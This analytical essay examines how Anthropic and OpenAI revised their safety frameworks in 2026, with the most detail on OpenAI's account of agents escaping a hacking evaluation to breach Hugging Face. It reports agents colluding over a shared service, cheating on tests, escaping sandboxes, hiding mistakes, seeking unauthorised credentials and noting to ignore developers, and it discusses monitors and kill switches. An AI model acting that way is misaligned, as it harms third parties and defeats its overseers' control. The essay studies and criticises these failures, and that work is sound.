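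Williams and Freund suggested another check when they criticized Anthropic's politics. If only collective action can make higher safeguards possible, the company should campaign harder for regulation. By June 2026 it had suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Scientific American reported that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted this was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of development. These proposals are consistent with the company's diagnosis, but they require little of Anthropic until a law constrains it.

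### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers' questions led to version 3.1, in April 2026. Some were unsure whether the research threshold referred to AI capabilities improving twice as fast or to researchers becoming twice as productive. Researchers could produce twice as much without capabilities improving twice as fast. Anthropic said it meant faster progress in capabilities and rewrote the definition. It also clarified that it could still pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. The revision was small, but an outsider can trace each change to the confusion that prompted it.

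Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in external review. In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". It gave no example of a case the old wording had handled badly.

Anthropic revised the research threshold again in version 3.4, in July. People had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A critic could call the change a weakening, since the new definition excludes a case that the old one might have included. Anthropic still declared four months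 later that it had met the threshold.

Version 3.4 also limited access to fully unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Now Anthropic has to share them with only 200 employees, although the others still receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says that as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share with so many people. As a result, fewer employees can check its reasoning in full. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which makes it easier to follow the revisions alongside the company's risk assessments.

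### How Anthropic has graded its Roadmap

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and preserves the original wording of former goals on a separate page, *Previous goals*. Readers can therefore compare most of its grades with what it first promised.

| Goal | Target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Begun two by 2 April |
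| Study data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | Report due 1 April 2026; decision within six weeks of it | Report finished 29 March; no new goal, announced 5 May |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
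| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, partly done |
| Outperform the bug bounty at finding ways around filters | 1 January 2027 | Met 6 October |

The bug bounty result is the most precise. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones.

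Anthropic postponed the plan for a secure research environment to use the same resources for many smaller security improvements. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy drew effort away from this sort of work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April, so the postponement probably reflected a real change of priorities. In October, Anthropic said that it had built prototypes and listed the controls it needed, but had not focused on the physical security meant to accompany them.

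The most revealing goal concerns Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. In July, the company made a change that it described as a clarification but that gave it more time to update the public version. The 90-day limit would now start when it deployed a model trained on a revised constitution, instead of when it revised the text internally.

As part of the same goal, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing. This is a good example of trying a safeguard and reporting a disappointing result, but the result could mean either that the data were clean or that the check was too weak to detect problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting known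 violations in the data and counting how many the check caught.

The company had also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, for example by checking whether its methods could expose models it had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this testing, but less than it had intended. For this part of the goal, it had stated high confidence in everything except interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Yet it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. Outsiders can see this misjudgement only because Anthropic wrote down its confidence beforehand.

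A harder case is Anthropic's goal, due on 1 January 2027, of keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for sabotage and security threats. In version 3.0, Anthropic listed this monitoring among the safeguards it would have for models that can automate research. In November, before the goal was due, it determined that it had met the research threshold. That determination is based on future models, so Anthropic may still have the monitoring in place in time.

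## OpenAI's framework before and after the 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI last revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to work out which of its assumptions had been wrong. It published a detailed technical account and changed much of its daily practice, but as of early December it does not appear to have published the new framework it promised in August.

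### The April 2025 revision

In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. The second version keeps only the top two levels. In its change note, OpenAI explains that a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a model with Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

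The revision introduced five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that AI makes possible something people could not already do. Its harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI put five other risks, including long-range autonomy and models undermining safeguards, in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the criteria.

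OpenAI wrote that it had "learned a great deal" from its own testing, outside experts and the wider field, but it was much less specific about which lesson had led to which change.

| Change in April 2025 | Experience OpenAI cited |
|---|---|
| Five criteria for tracked risks | None beyond the general statement |
| Persuasion moved to usage rules and misuse investigations | None |
| Low and medium levels removed | None |
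| More automated testing | Better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run |
| Separate reports on safeguards | Its earlier reports had concentrated on capabilities |
| Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None |

The change to testing is the easiest to follow. Models were improving between major training runs, so OpenAI added automated tests that it could run more often, and kept slower expert reviews to check that the tests measured the right things. OpenAI had also published test results for six products under the old framework, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Those results would have been an obvious source of lessons for the other changes, but the note draws on none of them.

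The note also does not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. OpenAI may have thought it could find and stop an influence campaign before the damage became permanent, but readers have to guess. They therefore cannot tell what evidence would lead OpenAI to return persuasion to the framework.

OpenAI says the two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments, which suggests that Low and Medium had little practical effect. But Low and Medium let outsiders see a model's risk rising before it became High. Google DeepMind added lower levels to its own framework a year later for a similar purpose.

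Before using the clause about rivals, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. OpenAI did not name a release that prompted the clause. It may have been planning ahead, as Anthropic had with a similar exception six months earlier.

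### Warnings before the breach

The models in the July incident were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone and many to have no internet access. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

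A second warning came on 27 June, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected suspicious activity inside the company's research systems. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, brought up a rebuilt version and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

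On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a security incident, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI still did not know that the incident was connected to its own evaluations. Another internal alert on 19 July finally led staff to stop the evaluations. They made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and informed the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, only partly explains why the earlier warnings did not lead to a halt. It says that the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication, which helps explain why they restarted the evaluations. This does not explain the decision of 27 June, because the responders knew about the message board by then. The summary does not mention that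 decision.

The agents were taking a hacking test, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere may have looked normal. The on-call staff may also have doubted their authority to stop a research run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that unclear authority was at least part of the problem. According to the technical report, such behaviours also "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

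The repair in early July was single-loop learning, in that responders fixed faults in a piece of software and resumed testing. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand what the episode meant for model containment or alignment. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found another one within about a day.

It was also a failure of institutional memory. One group of staff had seen the message board in May and another in June, but the leaders dealing with the July outage worked without knowing of either observation. The rebuild then cleared the message board as a side effect. If staff had been required to check a shared log of odd behaviour before restarting an evaluation, they might have connected these events.

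### What the August review covered

People outside OpenAI wanted details of the incident quickly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) included the question of how the AI had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. OpenAI promised a technical report, with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee, and published it on 26 August.

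OpenAI ran the main investigation itself. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had hired to assist its lawyers, helped validate the key findings. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report.

OpenAI's review examines the models thoroughly. The agents searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test questions. Training had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of cheating, and OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI had also taught models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes some then generalised this to cooperating in ways it had not approved.

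The test had a problem too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI expected a hard test to measure skill, but some of the tasks encouraged cheating instead. In response, OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. An outsider can follow this lesson from the original expectation to the change in training.

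The review discusses people's decisions in much less detail. The technical report covers only technical lessons and says that OpenAI is still reviewing separately how it responds to alignment incidents. It therefore does not explain the reasoning behind the June decision, or what evidence staff needed before restarting on 7 July. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Only the summary, published the same day, admits a mistake, by saying that they "should have".

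The independent assessment does not fill this gap, since OpenAI describes it as an assessment of how the models behaved. There is good reason to keep parts of a process review private, because staff may then speak more openly, which a blameless review requires. OpenAI could still publish the conclusions without naming anyone.

### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI ran the hacking evaluations without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. Afterwards it tested retrospectively whether those safeguards would have helped. Staff applied some to records of the agents' actions, and recreated the situation with others in place.

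One safeguard, auto-review, uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. Other monitors check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble. OpenAI concluded that the version of these monitors it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a recreated evaluation, giving models the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems.

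By 1 September, OpenAI had drawn a stronger conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes the production safeguards it had at the time "would have prevented" the incident. The published tests only partly support this.

The biggest difficulty is that flagging an action does not stop it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. A replay can test whether a monitor would have raised an alert, but not how the people on call would have responded. Auto-review can block actions directly, so this difficulty applies less to it. But if a safeguard had blocked one route, the agents might well have looked for another, as they did after the July repair, and the records can't show what they would have done.

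Hindsight also makes the results look better. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they should do well when tested on that incident. The technical report calls some of the results "preliminary experiments", but the summary omits this qualification.

OpenAI found that some production safeguards, which are meant to block dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the models' responses in the evaluation as unsafe. These safeguards would have prevented the incident only by making the test impossible. It is more useful to identify safeguards that can run without distorting the results, such as monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach.

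OpenAI also turned the incident into a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while its newer model, Astra, never did. This is stronger evidence than a replay because the models were free to choose what to do.

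OpenAI did not say how many tests Astra took, and too few tests could miss rare behaviour. If a model makes no attempts in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With no attempts in 1,000 tests, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 3,000 attempts per million runs. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested. The agents in July often reasoned explicitly about how the evaluation would grade them.

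Incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve its monitors would provide better evidence. OpenAI could also run unannounced drills to measure how staff respond, and publish the rate of false alarms, since people tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

### Two pauses and a second escape

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

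Under the most important new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, unless they have a good reason to let it continue. In June, an evaluation continued because responders did not think they had to stop it. OpenAI has not said that this decision led to the rule, but the rule would have made the decision much harder to justify.

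OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after saying that its process review was still under way. It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it had not published any conclusions from the review by then.

Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have held, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors detected the agent's access.

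Here OpenAI could compare the event with an explicit expectation, which made it clear what had failed. It stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to EconoTimes, the training and evaluation pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, although OpenAI announced it only around 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. In the summer, almost eight weeks had passed between the first signs of unapproved internet access and the resulting halt.

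OpenAI had therefore become much quicker to stop, but its network restrictions were weaker than it had believed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. The most capable research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable. Control Room looks like a direct response to the reported failure, although OpenAI may already have been working on it.

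### OpenAI's incident disclosures

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published a procedure for reporting new ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented data and looked for credentials they had no permission to use. In one case, agents uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing service despite instructions to use only local files. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore developers' messages. The earliest incident was from the previous October.

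Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. The company aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will usually involve another company, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI can publish an early notice while it investigates, but legal and security obligations may delay the details.

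This procedure would have given the team that noticed the message board in May an obvious way to report it, though the team would still have had to recognise that the behaviour was worth reporting. OpenAI also says it favours disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, which suits early warnings. But an incident like the Hugging Face breach would probably go on the slowest track because it involves another company, so OpenAI may take the longest to disclose the cases with the greatest consequences for outsiders.

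In September, OpenAI said that employees who disagreed with a decision not to disclose could go to senior leadership. By November, according to EconoTimes, these disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group. This may mean that people with more expertise make the decision, but it is still made inside the company.

The procedure soon faced outside scrutiny. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. One agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon reported that Transluce, which evaluates AI, had separately described an unsuccessful attempt by agents to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce said the agents appeared to be OpenAI's, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

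According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments. The state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, so the number does not prove that the company has hidden dozens of cases. OpenAI could make its disclosures easier to judge by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it decides not to disclose, and how often someone contests that decision.

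Accounts also differ on what the incidents have in common. Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts had been warning that basic security controls could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both inadequate internal controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The technical report supports Chen's view. Agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities, but some of OpenAI's early repairs were ordinary, such as no longer giving new research jobs shared credentials. If OpenAI attributes too much to the models' new abilities, it may neglect simpler weaknesses in its own systems.

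### A framework still unwritten

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The breach was only one of the reasons for the change. On 7 August, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was not involved in the breach.

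The rewrite was still in progress on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines, which OpenAI called early, include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

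OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. EconoTimes reported the same day that OpenAI had rated new models as High or Critical, so the company was evidently still using the 2025 levels. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May, explains how the company meets legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

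Changing practice first and writing the rules later can be sensible. Anthropic wrote the rule first with its sixfold safety buffer, and later had to remove it. OpenAI's controls changed several times between July and November, so a framework written in August would have been out of date by then. But while the new rules are scattered across blog posts, outsiders can't easily tell which are firm commitments, or notice when OpenAI quietly drops one.

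The July incident also exposed some specific problems that the new framework could address. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the Critical level. This rule relied on the assumption that models below this level were dangerous mainly when the public could use them. However, the main model in the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI had not rated any model as Critical at the time. OpenAI has already abandoned the assumption in practice and now requires monitoring during training for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding this requirement to the framework would be double-loop learning with an identifiable cause.

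The Critical threshold may also need revision. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached it. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The technical report says the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which sounds very similar. Yet OpenAI called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, and did not explain why the earlier models fell short.

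OpenAI might reply that no single agent could have done it. The agents shared discoveries, and so achieved far more together than any of them was likely to have managed alone. But the threshold refers to what "the model" can do, without specifying whether that means one copy or hundreds working together. Until OpenAI settles this, two evaluators could rate the same events differently.

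## Outside reviewers and laws that govern framework changes

When a company explains why it revised its safety framework, readers mostly have to rely on the company's account of what happened under the old version. An outside reviewer can check that account against evidence the public does not see, and laws can require the company to give one. By late 2026 Anthropic was working with outside reviewers, and California and the European Union had rules about framework changes. However, neither Anthropic's policy nor these rules require a company to get outside approval before it adopts a new version.

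### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report, its regular public assessment of the danger from its models. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October.

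For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had limited access, worked only from the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after seeing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

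The eight claims in the contents list of Anthropic's report offer three main kinds of reassurance. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). The second is that they are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed. The third is that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. A reader convinced by one of these can accept that the risk is low while doubting the other two.

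METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

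This kind of agreement does not last long, because each more capable model weakens the argument from limited ability. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem by listing as limitations the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their abilities change suddenly with scale, and that they recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

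In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage. The argument can at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence from monitoring, access restrictions and tests of whether models tend to deceive, but it does not specify when the simple argument stops being enough. METR's review suggests that Anthropic should decide this soon, because METR had the least trust in the evidence that developers would then need.

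The review's main weakness is that METR depended on a document Anthropic had written. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they may not notice evidence that the company left out. Still, they could tell the public what conclusion some of the evidence that readers couldn't see supported. The public report already gave readers some reason for concern because it disclosed, among other things, a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

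### What Anthropic did with METR's criticism

Anthropic has not changed its policy since the review, and it does not appear to have announced any change to its reports in response. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, so it may be too early to expect such a change. But the policy only requires that report to cover changes in safeguards, missed goals and some deployment decisions, and Anthropic does not have to answer its reviewers' criticisms.

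METR's earlier reviews had more visible effects. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised version that METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. It also described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix, so outsiders could see how its assessment had changed between the drafts.

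In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

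METR expected Anthropic to revise this report too, and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could easily correct a miscounted answer, but a better survey would take time. These reviews are good evidence that outside criticism can change what Anthropic writes about its models, but weaker evidence that it changes the rules, because METR was not reviewing the policy.

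Five days before the misalignment review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, though it can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic linked the new arrangement to a commitment it had made in September and to a White House accord on superintelligence. It may also have known about METR's criticisms by then, since it saw the review before publication.

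METR published its first assessment of this kind on 5 November, after seeing a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

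The reviewers learned more in November than in October, but readers could check less of their reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence they cannot see. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but it does not help much with improving a framework. Someone deciding whether a threshold is in the right place, especially at another company, needs to know what happened as well as what METR concluded.

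Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. In her view, it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because they do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. METR's difficulty interpreting the November evidence supports this view. Even a reviewer with excellent access may be unable to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold if the threshold is hard to measure.

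Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers have written anything. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

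Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because Anthropic's staff had to put together a full set of records for someone else. Karnofsky had noticed a similar effect when Anthropic wrote its 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right. For now, "highly capable" means that the model meets the threshold for automated AI research.

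The company's leaders decide whether a model meets the first condition. The second applies if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it does. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the research threshold, although it was less confident than before. The policy therefore did not require it to commission METR's reviews. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This arrangement is awkward because Anthropic can avoid a mandatory review by judging that its models are below the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, which makes a mandatory review of future Risk Reports more likely.

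A full review gives the reviewer better terms than METR had in October. Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and may remove only what it must for legal reasons. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and how to reduce the risk. The reviewer also assesses the redactions in the public version. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

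The timing of external review is less good, because it comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and Trust review the report. Until it does, reviewers can influence the next decision more easily than the current one.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust more control. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. The power to request a review matters most, because the Trust can use it when management thinks no review is required. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not requested one for that month's report. That may have been reasonable, since METR was about to review parts of the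 report.

Anthropic's policy does not specify who pays the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review and their superiors must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says that a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which leaves room for paid work. Even an unpaid reviewer may want to keep the company's goodwill, because it needs access to do its job. So far METR does not seem to have been too lenient, since it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October.

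Outside reviewers need the right skills as well as access and independence. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thought evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Having several evaluators could make it easier to notice when one is too lenient, provided they examine some of the same evidence.

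Anthropic also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could establish whether a Risk Report was late, for example, but not whether its conclusion was right. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings or use them in its next revision.

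Outside reviewers have no formal role in revising Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It can ask outsiders for advice beforehand but does not have to. It could give a reviewer the draft and the evidence for each change, then publish the reviewer's comments with the final version. METR's two reviews of the sabotage report are an example of how this could be done.

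### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, whose safety and security chapter contains detailed rules for revising a framework.

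| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market |
| Earlier review | Company describes its own triggers | When there are reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined |
| Reasons for changes | Published justification for a material change | Changelog saying how and why, for every update |
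| Deadline | 30 days to publish the change and justification | Five business days to give the EU's AI Office the confirmed update |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Analysis of causes | Not required in the report | Required |

The EU's rules come closer to making a company learn from the last version of its framework. In its regular assessment, the company must record each time it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and decide what to correct. Anthropic voluntarily published a similar list of shortfalls in 2024. Google DeepMind's rules for reviewing its own framework closely resemble the EU's.

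However, most of this information goes to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California requires a company to publish its justification for a material change, but the law does not define what a good justification contains. The company does not have to say what it expected of the old rule or what happened under it, so a sentence about making the framework clearer might be enough. Neither the Code nor the California law explicitly requires companies to say whether their previous revision worked.

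California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm that has already occurred. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify, since nobody appears to have been hurt, yet it was more useful for revising a framework than many incidents that plainly qualify. The EU Code is better here because it lists near misses among the possible reasons to reassess a framework early.

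New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its rules for revising frameworks largely follow California's. The main difference is that it requires faster incident reporting. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers may be able to describe an incident in three days, but they will rarely be able to explain it that quickly. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after connecting the Hugging Face breach to its own tests, and it still had not finished reviewing its staff's response. A fast report is useful for warning others, but developers also need a later report on causes to inform a revision.

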